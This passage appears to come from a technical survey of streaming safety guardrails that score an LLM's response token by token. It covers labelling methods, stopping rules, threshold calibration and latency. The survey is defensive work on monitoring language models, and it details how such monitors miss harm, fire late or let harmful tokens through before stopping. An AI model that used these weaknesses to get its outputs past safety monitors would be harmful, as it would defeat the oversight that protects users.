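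In the example, the maximum is 1 at all six tokens, the same as the copied final label, while the minimum is 1 only at token 60, the same as the boundary label. Consistent with this, training on the maximum makes the guardrail flag more responses in time but also raises more false alarms. Training on the minimum makes it flag fewer in time and barely reduces false alarms, since the difference between 4.5% and 4.1% is only one or two of the test's roughly 370 harmless responses.

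The choice of rollout model also matters. The guardrail flagged 93.8% of harmful responses in time with continuations from Llama 3 8B alone, compared with 85.9% with those from Qwen2.5 7B. Perhaps Llama 3 8B more often turns a risky opening into a harmful response, which would raise the targets. A mixture of four models gave a better average F1 than either model, and also did better than 32 rollouts from two models. Using more varied rollout models may therefore help more than using many rollouts.

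Labelling fewer tokens made little difference. The standard setup labels each of the first 64 tokens and, in long responses, at least every second token after that. Labelling only the first token and every eighth one after it gave the same average F1. Labelling every fourth token instead of every eighth doubled the later labels but lowered the average to 81.1, so differences of this size may well be chance variation between training runs.

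Labels at every token therefore seem unnecessary, because two prefixes that differ by a few words usually have similar values and the classifier uses the same weights at every position. For a response of 300 tokens, labelling every eighth token cuts rollouts from 4,800 to about 600.

### Constructing the onset

A developer who generates the training responses can decide where the harm starts. For HaloGuard 2.0, Lenin and colleagues built a second training set of 106,043 responses, about half of them harmful. Of the harmful ones, 51.2% begin with a safe passage, such as a caveat, a refusal or an overview. The researchers generated the safe and harmful parts separately, so they know exactly where the harmful part begins.

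Let b_t be the boundary label at token t, with 0 for safe and 1 for harmful. The loss is a weighted average over the labelled tokens:

L = Σ_t w_t · BCE(b_t, p_t) / Σ_t w_t.

The weight w_t is λ for tokens within 16 positions of the onset and 1 elsewhere. Lenin and colleagues used λ = 5 for their first training set and λ = 3 for their second. In the example, 33 of the 100 tokens are within 16 positions of token 51, and with λ = 3 they carry about 60% of the total weight. Training therefore concentrates on the moment when the guardrail should react. Responses that are harmful from the first token have no such moment, so all their tokens get a weight of 1.

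This also yields a boundary score, but its labels use a little hindsight. The label is already 1 at token 51, although a reader who had seen only one word of the instructions might not find anything wrong. The judge for Qwen3Guard-Stream doesn't assign that label until token 60. HaloGuard 2.0 therefore has to predict a few words ahead near the onset.

Lenin and colleagues built the second training set because the guardrail trained on the first had learned to classify the prompt instead of the response. Only 2.2% of the 144,721 harmful responses in the first set contained any safe text before the harm. For the rest, the boundary label is 1 at every token, the same as the copied final label. More precise labelling can't fix this, because the classifier can match the labels on almost all of these responses without detecting a change from safe to harmful text.

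To measure the problem, they used pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful. A classifier that uses only the prompt gives both responses the same label, so it never gets both right. The first guardrail got both right in 13.9% of the pairs. The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues doesn't use the prompt at all, so it can't base its label directly on the prompt, but it also lacks context that can determine whether a response is harmful.

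Lenin and colleagues first tried to correct the shortcut by relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe, without adding matching harmful ones. False alarms halved, but recall fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because the guardrail had started to treat whole topics as safe. They then tried matched pairs in which different models wrote the safe and harmful responses. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose to 88%, but F1 on ordinary tests improved by only 0.16 points, probably in part because the guardrail had learned to recognise which model wrote each response. In the final set, the same model writes both responses in a pair, and a separate judge checks both labels.

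The researchers trained a copy of the first guardrail on this set and then averaged the weights of the two models. In an earlier round, the retrained copy no longer relied on the prompt shortcut, but it did worse than the original on ordinary tests, and its scores for safe and harmful responses were closer together.

### Marking harmful words in existing responses

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, labelled words in about 29,000 existing responses to create the FineHarm dataset. A language model first labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. Within harmful sentences, the researchers then labelled content words (such as nouns, verbs and adjectives) as harmful and function words (such as "to" and "the") as harmless.

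In the example, the sentence that begins "To do this to your neighbour" is harmful as a whole, so "do" and "neighbour" get a 1 before any instruction has appeared, while "to" and "your" get a 0. These labels roughly show which words belong to a harmful passage. They aren't boundary labels, because they can return to 0 after the onset, and they aren't values, because they don't depend on how the response might have continued.

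The guardrail trained on these labels, the Streaming Content Monitor, has one output that scores each token and another that scores the whole response at its last token. The second output is only for training. The loss has three parts:

L = α · L_tok + (1 − α) · L_resp + β · L_logic.

L_tok and L_resp are cross-entropy losses for the token labels and the response label, and α and β are weights. If r is the predicted probability that the whole response is harmful and m is the highest token score,

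L_logic = −log(1 − r + r · m).

This term penalises the monitor for scoring a response as harmful without scoring any token in it as harmful. With r = 0.9, the penalty is 1.27 when m = 0.2 and 0.09 when m = 0.9. The penalty always falls as m rises, so only L_tok discourages high token scores in a harmless response.

When Li and colleagues set α to 0, the monitor raised frequent false alarms, which they attribute to relying only on response-level information. But this setting also removes L_tok, so nothing pushes token scores down on harmless responses. The experiment therefore doesn't show that copying the final label to every prefix would fail.

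They also tried two other ways of marking words. One marked tokens whose probabilities differed greatly between a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it. The other had GPT-4o-mini delete words until the response became harmless, and marked the deleted words. Content-word labels gave the best F1, 97.9%, compared with 92.8% for deletion and 89.9% for probability differences. These figures measure how well whole responses were classified, so they don't show that the method marks the right words.

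FineHarm may also be easier than real traffic. The researchers discarded responses whose sentence labels contradicted the response label, which left 16,245 of the original 29,564 harmless responses. Each discarded harmless response contained at least one sentence that the labelling model had labelled harmful, so these responses probably included many of the borderline cases that cause false alarms.

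### Reading scores from existing features

A classifier trained to judge whole responses may already respond to harmful passages as it processes them. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts this signal without training on token labels. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero at any given token. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

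The researchers first run complete responses, labelled safe or unsafe, through a guardrail for whole responses and record the highest activation of each feature in each response. They then rank feature j by

s_j = (mean in unsafe responses − mean in safe responses) / (sum of the two standard deviations).

If a feature's highest activation averages 4.0 in unsafe responses and 1.0 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.0, its s_j is (4.0 − 1.0)/(2.0 + 1.0) = 1.0. The method keeps about 32 of the highest-ranked features. A token's score is the sum of these features' activations at that token, each multiplied by the feature's s_j.

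Suppose there are two features with weights 1.0 and 0.5, and their activations at token 60 are 3 and 2. The score is 3 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.0. The score is high where the text contains features typical of unsafe responses, and it can fall again afterwards. It is not a probability or a value. A developer still needs labelled responses to choose the features, and has to set a threshold on a scale with no natural meaning.

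The ranking could also pick up the wrong features. For example, a feature that activates at random on 1% of tokens appears in 63% of 100-token responses and 95% of 300-token ones. If the unsafe responses in the sample are longer, such a feature will seem to indicate harm. Using safe and unsafe responses of similar length would avoid this.

Fang and colleagues call the method training-free because it is meant to reuse published autoencoders, but they describe training an autoencoder on Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen for their main experiment. They also tested a version that trains a token classifier. For the classifier's training data, a token is labelled harmful if the whole response is unsafe and at least one of the three best features is active on that token. This version did slightly worse than the simple weighted sum.

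They also argue that guardrails trained on token labels intervene too early because they react to isolated keywords. Labels like those in FineHarm might encourage such reactions, since even "neighbour" can be labelled harmful. But the prompt shortcut that Lenin and colleagues found would also cause early interventions, as would a training target that is deliberately a forecast.

### When the guarded model is a different one

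A rollout target depends on which models generate the rollouts. If the base model in the example has had strong safety training and returns to harmless text 80% of the time after "you would first", its own risk at token 50 is 0.20, but the target from the four rollout models is 0.88. A guardrail trained on that target would probably stop the response there, even though the base model would usually have continued harmlessly. For a base model that produces harmful continuations more often than the rollout models, the score would be too low and the guardrail might act late.

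Copied labels have the same dependence, though it is less visible. Sharma and colleagues trained on answers from a model without harmlessness training and filtered out accidental refusals. In this data, a risky opening is rarely followed by a refusal, so the scores probably overstate the risk for an ordinary, safety-trained model. Overstating it may suit their purpose, because the guardrail matters most when the base model's own safety training has failed.

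Boundary labels depend much less on the base model than rollout targets do, because they mark whether the existing text is harmful, which doesn't depend on the model that writes the next word. They suit a guardrail that has to cover many base models, or a base model that its operator will replace often. Rollout targets make more sense when the developer can generate the rollouts with the model that the guardrail will protect. With boundary labels, it still matters which models write the training text. Lenin and colleagues used several models to write their first training set so that the guardrail wouldn't rely on one model's style.

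The judge introduces errors of its own. If it detects a share d of harmful completions and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the expected target for a prefix with true risk q is

q · d + (1 − q) · f.

With d = 0.90 and f = 0.05, a completely harmless prefix gets a target of 0.05 on average, and a prefix that always leads to harm gets 0.90. More rollouts reduce the random error but not this bias. The targets also depend on the judge's policy. For example, StreamGuard's targets count controversial responses as unsafe because its judge does. If the policy changes, a developer who has kept the rollouts can rescore them with a new judge, which takes much less compute than generating new rollouts.

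Changing the network inside the guardrail is easier. Different networks divide text into different tokens, so a label stored as "token 51" may point to the wrong place after the change. Kavumba and colleagues avoid this by attaching each target to the text of its prefix. They trained guardrails based on Gemma and Qwen on targets built with Llama's tokens, and the results were close to those of a Llama guardrail of similar size. They present this as an advantage over boundary labels, but HaloGuard 2.0's onsets can also be converted for any tokenizer because they are stored as character positions.

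## Turning token scores into a decision to stop

The simplest stopping rule halts a response the first time a token's score crosses a threshold. Each token is another chance to stop by mistake, so a threshold that rarely causes a false stop on a single token can still stop far too many acceptable responses.

Suppose each token of a harmless response has a 0.01% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 500 tokens crosses it is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^500, or about 4.9%. For 5,000 tokens it is 39%.

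Neighbouring tokens share almost the same prefix, so their scores are correlated and false flags tend to come in runs. If a guardrail flags the same 0.01% of harmless tokens but in runs of ten, a new run starts at only one token in 100,000. The chance of a false alarm is then about 0.5% for 500 tokens and 4.9% for 5,000. Adding up the per-token probabilities gives an upper limit of 5% for 500 tokens, regardless of how the scores depend on each other, but the actual rate could be far lower.

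A developer therefore can't tell from the per-token rate how many harmless responses a guardrail will stop. The developer has to run the complete rule on many harmless responses and count how many it stops at any point. Lee, Han and Kim (2026) make the same argument in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* about rules that cut a model's reasoning short to save computation. Each intermediate step is another opportunity to stop wrongly, so the error to control is a wrong stop at any step.

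### What each stopping rule misses

The table applies five rules to four invented responses. Scores are probabilities of harm, and any token not mentioned scores about 0.05.

| Stopping rule | Harmless, one score of 0.92 | Harmless and long, three scattered scores of 0.75 | Harmful, 0.80 at every token from 101 on | Harmful, only two tokens: 0.60 and 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score of at least 0.90 | False alarm | Continues | Never stops | Stops at token 2 |
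| Two consecutive scores of at least 0.70 | Continues | Continues | Stops at token 102 | Never stops |
| Three scores of at least 0.70, anywhere | Continues | False alarm | Stops at token 103 | Never stops |
| One score of at least 0.975, or two consecutive scores of at least 0.70 | Continues | Continues | Stops at token 102 | Stops at token 2 |
| Average of the last 16 scores at least 0.70 | Continues | Continues | Stops at token 114 | Never stops |

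A rule that stops the response whenever one token's score crosses a threshold also stops it on isolated spikes. Raising the threshold prevents some of these false alarms, but it also lets through harmful passages with moderately high scores. Qwen3Guard-Stream instead requires two flagged tokens in a row, which filters out isolated spikes but delays the stop by one token.

Li and colleagues let the operator choose a number k and stop the response once their monitor has flagged k tokens. A larger k means fewer false alarms but more missed harm. The flags don't have to be consecutive and the count never resets, so a long harmless response is more likely to be stopped than a short one. If the monitor has a 0.1% chance of flagging each harmless token, independently of the others, a rule with k = 3 stops 1.4% of harmless 500-token responses but 88% of harmless 5,000-token ones. Requiring two consecutive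 flags instead would stop only about 0.5% of the longer ones.

HaloGuard 2.0 uses the fourth rule, which Lenin and colleagues designed to stop harmful responses of one to three tokens. Rules based on long runs or window averages can't do this, but they can still get good test results because very short harmful answers are rare in most test sets. The 0.975 threshold catches a short answer in which one token is clearly harmful, and the two-token condition catches a gradual drift into harm. The rule does better in the table than it would in practice. A harmless response with one score of 0.98 would trigger it, and a one-word harmful answer with a score of 0.90 would get through. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 needs three consecutive scores of at least 0.675, so it can't flag an answer of one or two tokens.

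*Constitutional Classifiers++* smooths the scores before comparing them with a threshold. During training, it averages the probe's logits over 16 tokens, where the logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). If harmless tokens have a logit of −6, one stray token at +10 only raises the average to −5, still a confident "harmless". If a harmful passage has logits of +4, the average takes ten tokens to rise above zero. When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the window:

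s_t = (1 − a) · s_(t−1) + a · z_t,

where z_t is the newest logit and a is a number between 0 and 1. Older tokens gradually lose influence, and the system stores only one number between tokens. In tests on recorded attacks, smoothing and the weighted training loss each made the probe more robust, and together they worked best. The delay probably matters little for this system, whose purpose is to block detailed weapons instructions, since those take more than a few words. It would be a poor choice for a guardrail that has to catch one-word answers.

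After fixing the form of the rule, a developer has to choose its thresholds. Lenin and colleagues tried pairs of thresholds in steps of 0.025 and kept the pair with the best average F1 on whole responses across six test sets. Choosing the pair on half of each set and testing it on the other half lowered F1 only from 83.6 to 83.3, so the choice wasn't badly overfitted. But the best F1 depends on how common harmful responses are in the tests, and the chosen rule flagged 14.3% of the harmless ones. An operator who can tolerate only one false alarm per thousand harmless responses needs to set the thresholds for that rate directly.

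### The guarantee that exact values would give

Repeated testing would be much less of a problem if the scores were exact values. Einbinder and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance that the value of a safe response ever falls below a threshold c, and the bound doesn't depend on the response's length.

The proof follows the odds of harm, (1 − V)/V, where V is the value. Consider only the responses that do end safely. By the earlier formula for successful responses, the next token after a prefix with value V is v with probability π(v) · V(v)/V, where V(v) is the value after adding v. The average odds after the next token are therefore

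Σ_v π(v) · (V(v)/V) · (1 − V(v))/V(v) = Σ_v π(v) · (1 − V(v))/V = (1 − V)/V.

V(v) cancels, and the last step holds because the value has zero expected change under the base model. So among safe responses, the odds of harm also have zero expected change. (If some tokens make harm certain, they never occur in safe responses, and the average odds can only go down.)

The value is below c exactly when the odds are above (1 − c)/c. Follow each safe response until its odds first cross that line, or to its end if they never do. The average odds at that point are still at most the starting odds, (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance of a safe response to this prompt. If a share f of the safe responses cross the line, they alone contribute at least f · (1 − c)/c to the average. Therefore

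f ≤ c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p.

This last argument is Ville's inequality, a standard result about processes that never go below zero and don't rise on average. If 95% of responses to every prompt are safe, the second factor is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The bound is then 1.3% for c = 0.2, 5.3% for c = 0.5, and 21% for c = 0.8. It doesn't depend on the response's length, because an exact value falls only when the risk has really risen. Most responses that reach a very low value do end in harm.

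When p differs between prompts, Einbinder and colleagues average (1 − p)/p over the safe responses. The result equals (1 − p)/p with p set to the overall share of safe responses, so the bound can be low overall even when some users face a high rate of false alarms. Suppose nine prompts in ten almost never lead to an unsafe response and the tenth does half the time. Then 95% of all responses are safe, and the bound at c = 0.2 is 1.3%. But for safe responses to the risky prompts the bound is 25%, and nearly all the false alarms could fall on people who ask about sensitive subjects.

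The bound can also be much higher than the actual false-alarm rate. Suppose one token moves the value from 0.95 to either 1 or just under 0.2. The lower branch then contains 6.25% of all responses, and a fifth of those end safely, so 1.3% of safe responses cause a false alarm, which matches the bound. If the lower branch has a value of 0.05 instead, only 0.28% of safe responses pass through it, but the bound at c = 0.2 is unchanged. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, explain that thresholds based on Ville's inequality are conservative because they have to hold for every possible process of this kind. A threshold measured on sample runs of one particular process can be less strict, but it applies only up to a fixed length and needs sample runs that resemble future ones.

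### Setting the threshold on held-out responses

No deployed guardrail has exact values, and the proof does not hold for learned values. A learned value can drop at a harmless phrase that looks dangerous, and a longer response has more chances to contain one. For example, if the estimate drops to 0.1 whenever a response mentions a knife, a rule with c = 0.2 will stop every recipe that mentions one, regardless of the bound.

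Einbinder and colleagues restore a guarantee with conformal calibration, a method that relies only on how a new response ranks among earlier ones. Calibration here means setting a threshold to meet a target error rate. It has four steps:

1. Train the value estimator and make no further changes to it.
2. Have the base model answer new prompts from the expected traffic, and keep the safe responses.
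3. Record the lowest estimated value in each of these responses.
4. Choose the highest c that leaves few enough of these minimums below it.

With 999 safe responses and a 5% target, c is the 50th lowest minimum. A new safe response's minimum is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 50 in 1,000 chance of falling below c. This is also the chance that at least one token's score in the response falls below c, because that happens exactly when the minimum does.

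The argument requires exchangeability, which means the held-out safe responses and the new one would be equally likely in any order. Random draws from the same traffic and the same base model satisfy this. An inaccurate estimator still meets the target, but only with a very low threshold, so it misses more harm.

A guarantee on false alarms does not ensure that the guardrail catches much harm. In the experiments, which used the threshold to filter candidate tokens rather than to halt, the false-alarm rate closely followed the target across its whole range. But on one dataset, where 84% of the base model's responses were harmless, that share was about 83% with a 5% target and about 94% with a 45% target.

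Very low targets need more data and cleaner labels. A 0.1% target needs at least 999 safe responses, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the lowest of their minimum scores. One harmful response mislabelled as safe could then set the threshold, probably far too low. Einbinder and colleagues labelled responses with a language model, whose labels matched their own on 91.4% of a balanced sample of 280. A developer with a strict target should at least check the lowest-scoring calibration responses by hand.

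The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration responses and a 0.1% target, the threshold's actual false-alarm rate has about a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3%. With 99,999 responses, the rate will almost always be between 0.07% and 0.13%.

The same method works for other stopping rules, as long as one number per response determines whether the rule fires. With scores where high means harmful, that number is:

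- the highest score, for a single threshold;
- the highest value of min(p_(t−1), p_t), for two consecutive flags;
- the k-th highest score, for a count of k flags;
- the highest smoothed score, for a moving average.

HaloGuard 2.0's rule has two thresholds, so a developer would have to hold one fixed and calibrate the other. Calibrating every rule to the same false-alarm rate also makes comparisons fair, because the rules then differ only in how much harm they catch and how soon.

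### Correcting each step or calibrating the maximum

The Bonferroni correction is a traditional way to handle repeated tests. It divides the allowed false-alarm rate equally among them. If the overall rate must stay below 5% over 18 steps, each step's threshold is set to give a false-alarm rate of 5%/18, or about 0.28%.

*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with calibrating the highest score of the whole run. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in steps, and the paper's detector tries to tell before the last step whether the result will copy a training image. The table gives the paper's results at a 5% target for two kinds of score. The last row uses the paper's formulas to calculate the minimum number of runs for a text guardrail.

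| | Separate threshold at each of 18 steps | One threshold for the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1.7% and 2.1% | 5.0% and 4.4% |
| Copies detected | 99.4% for both | 99.6% and 99.8% |
| Calibration runs needed | 359 | 19 |
| Runs needed for 500 tokens and a 0.1% target | 499,999 | 999 |

The per-step correction produces fewer than half of the allowed false alarms because scores at neighbouring steps depend strongly on each other. A run that crosses the threshold at one step often crosses it again at the next, and the correction counts the two crossings separately. With one of the two scores, calibrating the maximum also led to clearly earlier detection. The detection rates are high partly because Jing and colleagues left out images that were neither clear copies nor clearly new, so these rates don't predict how well a text guardrail would do. But the data requirement follows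 from the arithmetic, so it applies to text too and makes per-token correction impractical for long responses.

A single threshold works less well if harmless responses tend to score highest in their first few tokens, because those tokens then determine the threshold for the rest. Ding and colleagues allow the threshold to vary with position. The developer chooses the threshold's relative height at each position in advance, divides each score by the relative height at its position, and calibrates the maximum of the results. The relative heights must be chosen without using the calibration runs. A very small relative height at one position can raise the threshold at all the others.

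### Accurate probabilities and low false-alarm rates

Calibration can also mean that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a guardrail gives many responses a 30% probability of harm, about 30% of them should be harmful. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions, and averages the differences, weighted by group size.

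A guardrail's usefulness for stopping responses depends on its operating point, which is its false-alarm rate and recall at the chosen threshold. Accurate probabilities don't guarantee a good operating point. If 10% of responses are harmful, a guardrail that gives every response a probability of 10% has no calibration error, but it doesn't separate harmful responses from harmless ones. A score can also separate them almost perfectly and still be a poor estimate of the probability of harm.

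*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes ResponseGuard, which reads a request, a response and sometimes an image, and returns a probability of harm without writing out any reasoning. Its calibration error was 4.3%. Dividing its logits by one constant, called a temperature, reduced the error to 1.5%. With a temperature of 2, for example, a logit of 4 (a 98% probability of harm) becomes 2 (88%). Dividing by a temperature changes the probabilities but not their order, so it can't improve recall at any given false-alarm rate.

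Na also tested ResponseGuard on streaming responses, running it after each sentence and stopping the response at a probability of 0.5. It stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Na chose this threshold to stop harmful answers early rather than to limit false alarms. Another likely reason for the false alarms is that a single sentence above the threshold is enough to stop a response. The calibration figure doesn't measure the highest score over a stream, so a well-calibrated guardrail can still stop many harmless responses at 0.5.

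Na's comparison guardrail writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In 99.8% of cases, its verdict had a probability of almost exactly 0 or 1. When Na limited false alarms to 1%, the guardrail kept only about a tenth of its recall. Ties or near-ties in the scores can cause this kind of drop. Suppose that 2% of harmless responses and 85% of harmful ones all score exactly 1. A threshold must flag all of these tied responses or none of them. Flagging them would exceed the 1% limit, so the guardrail would have to let them all through, including the harmful ones. Na doesn't give ResponseGuard's recall at a 1% limit, so the size of its advantage at that limit is unknown.

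There is less evidence on probabilities at individual tokens. Einbinder and colleagues divided responses into quarters and compared the estimated values in each quarter with how the responses ended. Across three datasets, the calibration error was between 0.127 and 0.204 and did not fall steadily towards the end of the response. When they grouped responses by length on one dataset, the error was between 0.146 and 0.173. These errors are several times larger than ResponseGuard's 4.3% (0.043) on complete responses, but the models and data are different, so token-level scoring may not be the cause.

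Their training method probably explains part of the error. Unsafe responses were rare, so the loss weighted them at 0.7 and safe ones at 0.3. With ordinary cross-entropy, these weights alone would turn a true risk of 10% into a prediction of 0.07/(0.07 + 0.27), about 21%. The ranking was still good, with an AUC of about 0.94 to 0.96 in each quarter of the response. A stopping rule can therefore use the scores as they are if its threshold comes from held-out responses, but not if it treats 0.2 as a real 20% chance.

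Token scores could have a low average error and still be badly wrong where the guardrail decides to stop, because it stops a response at its most suspicious token and such tokens are a small fraction of the total. A more informative test would be to take the prefixes at which the guardrail would stop, generate rollouts from them and count how many end in harm. The precision of any such measurement depends on the number of responses rather than tokens, because all the tokens of a response share one outcome.

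### Changes in traffic, language and length

A threshold calibrated on one kind of traffic may not give the same false-alarm rate on another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* set the thresholds of two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and a chatbot. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, so the public conversations were only a rough guide to the production rate. The newest system flagged 0.05% over a month.

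The share of harmful responses affects the two kinds of calibration differently. Suppose a guardrail's probabilities are accurate on a test set where half the responses are harmful, and it is then deployed where 1% are. If harmful and harmless responses each look the same as before, the odds of harm at any score are 99 times lower, so a score of 0.9 means an 8% chance of harm. The false-alarm rate at a given threshold doesn't change, because it depends only on the harmless responses.

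The share of harmless responses flagged does change with the kind of harmless response. Using the same rule on all six English test sets, HaloGuard 2.0 flagged none of the harmless responses in one set, about 5% in two others and 27% in the worst. Some of this reflects disagreement about what counts as harmful. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed the errors of an intermediate version, they attributed 19% to wrong labels in the tests and 18% to differences in policy.

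Error rates also vary widely by language. Using the same rule, the multilingual HaloGuard wrongly flagged 4.7% of harmless responses in English, 10.0% in Thai and 12.8% in Hindi. It also missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English, 12.0% in Thai and 22.2% in Hindi. An operator could even out the false-alarm rates by calibrating a separate threshold for each language. But in Hindi, a threshold that reduced false alarms would make the guardrail miss even more harmful responses, because the scores separate harmful from harmless text less well in that language. Only a better classifier can fix that.

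A stopping rule has more chances to fire on a longer response. If it has an independent 1% chance of stopping a harmless response in every 300 tokens, it will stop 9.6% of harmless responses that are 3,000 tokens long. Developers should therefore calibrate the threshold on responses as long as the ones users will see, and recalibrate when a new base model writes longer answers. Lee and colleagues warn that the old threshold can still be applied after such a change, but its guarantee no longer holds.

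Their alternative needs no calibration data. It tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets at each step that a signal will rise above its recent trend. If the signal has no tendency to rise, the gambler can't expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 1/α units is at most α. For α = 5%, the rule stops once the gambler has 20 units. A gambler who gains 25% at every step gets there in 14 steps, so the rule needs sustained evidence.

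Lee and colleagues used this to stop mathematical reasoning once a model's intermediate answers had become stable. With at most half the usual tokens, the model got 56.7% of problems right, compared with 53.8% for a calibrated threshold on the same signal and 72.6% with the full number of tokens. The guarantee limits how often the rule fires when the signal has no upward tendency, but not how often it stops on a wrong answer. In a guardrail, it would limit false alarms only if harm scores had no tendency to rise in harmless responses. A harmless chemistry lesson that gradually approaches a dangerous reaction could easily break that condition.

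## Keeping the classifier fast enough

A stopping rule can only act on scores that have already arrived. While the guardrail computes a score, the model may go on writing and the user may go on reading, so a slow guardrail either lets harmful text through or makes people wait. Four measurements describe the effect:

- Time to first visible text: how long the user waits before any of the response appears.
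- Added time per token: how much longer each token takes because of the guardrail.
- Total time: how long the whole response takes.
- Harmful text shown: how many harmful tokens appear before the stop.

Improving one often worsens another, as when an operator holds back the whole response until a final check.

The amount of harmful text shown depends only partly on speed. Suppose the onset is token o and the stopping rule fires on the score of token s. The model writes d more tokens while the guardrail computes that score, and the system keeps the newest b tokens hidden in a buffer. The number of harmful tokens shown is

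max(0, s + d − b − o + 1).

With o = 201, s = 212, d = 3 and no buffer, the user sees 15 harmful tokens. Even an instant guardrail (d = 0) would show 12, because the classifier's score isn't high enough until the twelfth. A 15-token buffer would hide all 15, but at 50 tokens per second it would delay the first visible text by 0.3 seconds.

### Delay and throughput

Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard 2.0 takes 0.37 ms per token per stream when one H100 GPU monitors 64 responses at once. This figure measures throughput. The guardrail reads one new token from each of the 64 responses in a single 23.7 ms step, and 23.7/64 is 0.37. Each response still waits the full 23.7 ms for each new score, so the guardrail can keep up with at most about 42 tokens per second in each response.

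A step takes 22.2 ms with one response to monitor, only slightly less than with 64, because most of that time is spent launching GPU operations rather than doing arithmetic. The step also takes about as long after 1,024 response tokens as after 128, because three quarters of the network's layers carry a fixed-size summary from token to token.

The number of GPUs an operator needs depends on the classifier's throughput. At 64 streams per GPU, 1,000 simultaneous responses would need 16 GPUs. Even with enough GPUs, scores can arrive too late if the classifier's delay is too long.

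Kavumba and colleagues measured delay directly, also on H100s. The smallest StreamGuard, with 0.3 billion parameters, takes 2.4 ms per decision, and the 8-billion-parameter version takes 9.5 ms. Llama 3 8B generates a token every 9.8 ms and Llama 3 70B every 99.2 ms, so on average every version keeps up with both. But the 8-billion-parameter version uses 97% of the time between Llama 3 8B's tokens, so it would sometimes fall behind. It is also as large as Llama 3 8B, so running it alongside that model roughly doubles the computation.

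A smaller classifier is not always faster. HaloGuard 2.0 has a tenth as many parameters as the largest StreamGuard, but its steps take more than twice as long. Lenin and colleagues expect HaloGuard's single-stream delay to fall substantially if the GPU records its sequence of operations once and replays it, but they did not test this.

If HaloGuard 2.0 monitored Llama 3 8B at these speeds, the model would write 2.3 tokens in the time the guardrail took to score one. Kavumba and colleagues estimate the extra tokens shown by rounding this ratio up and subtracting one, which gives two. Their estimate covers the delay from a single decision but leaves out the backlog that builds up if the guardrail scores tokens strictly one at a time. Such a guardrail reaches token 100 after 2.2 seconds, when the model has already written about 227. The guardrail could avoid the backlog by scoring all the waiting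 tokens in one pass, which should take little longer than scoring one. Steering is more demanding, because it may have to score several candidates for every token.

### Checking one sentence while the model writes the next

A guardrail can also check less often. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter classifier that reads the response after each sentence. Tokens first go into a hidden buffer. When a sentence is complete, the classifier checks the response so far while the model writes the next sentence, and the system shows a sentence only after it passes.

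Let N be the number of tokens, M the number of sentences, D the time per check and v the model's speed in tokens per second. Yu and colleagues compare three arrangements:

- One check at the end: N/v + D.
- Blocking checks, where the model pauses after each sentence: N/v + M · D.
- Checks alongside generation: N/v + (M − 1) · max(0, D − N/(M · v)) + D.

In the third formula, N/(M · v) is the time the model takes to write a sentence. Any check before the last causes a delay only if it takes longer than that. The last check always adds its full time because the model has nothing left to write.

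Their average response has 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and each check takes 36 ms. The table assumes a model that writes 50 tokens per second and leaves out the time to read the prompt.

| Arrangement | First visible text | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 0.02 s | 3.20 s |
| One check at the end | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
| Blocking checks | 0.24 s | 3.78 s |
| Checks alongside generation | 0.24 s | 3.24 s |

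Checking a response while the model writes it takes no longer in total than checking it once at the end, and the first sentence appears three seconds sooner. This holds as long as the model writes no faster than about 278 tokens per second, or ten tokens every 36 ms. At 320 tokens per second, the checks add about 0.1 seconds in total.

Yu and colleagues got these results by replaying finished responses with the formulas, which treat all sentences as equally long. Real sentences vary in length, particularly because their method also ends a "sentence" at every comma. A chunk like "However," leaves little time to check the chunk before it. A 200-token list without commas or full stops would stay hidden for four seconds, so a production system would need a maximum chunk length.

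The time per check may also be longer. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) sets a target of under 100 ms for 90% of calls to a guardrail that answers "allow" or "block" with one token. The guardrail spends almost all of that time reading the input. Every call begins with the same long instructions, so the system stores the results of processing them and reads only the new text. At 100 ms per check, Yu and colleagues' average response would take 4.8 seconds if generation paused for each check and 3.3 seconds if the checks ran alongside generation.

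Across five test sets, SentGuard first judged a harmful response "unsafe" 5% to 27% of the way through, which saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per response, depending on the set.

### Tokens, sentences or fixed chunks

Yu and colleagues also argue that sentence checks are more accurate. In their view, single tokens carry too little meaning, so token-level guardrails make unstable decisions, raise false alarms and need too many calls.

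SentGuard generates its verdict as text and takes 36 ms per call, so if it were called at every token, it could not keep up with a model that generates a token every 20 ms. But a guardrail that outputs a number at each token processes the response only once and keeps its internal state from one token to the next.

A token-level guardrail scores each token using the text that precedes it. At the end of a sentence it has processed as much text as SentGuard, but it also produces scores mid-sentence, when the meaning may still be unclear.

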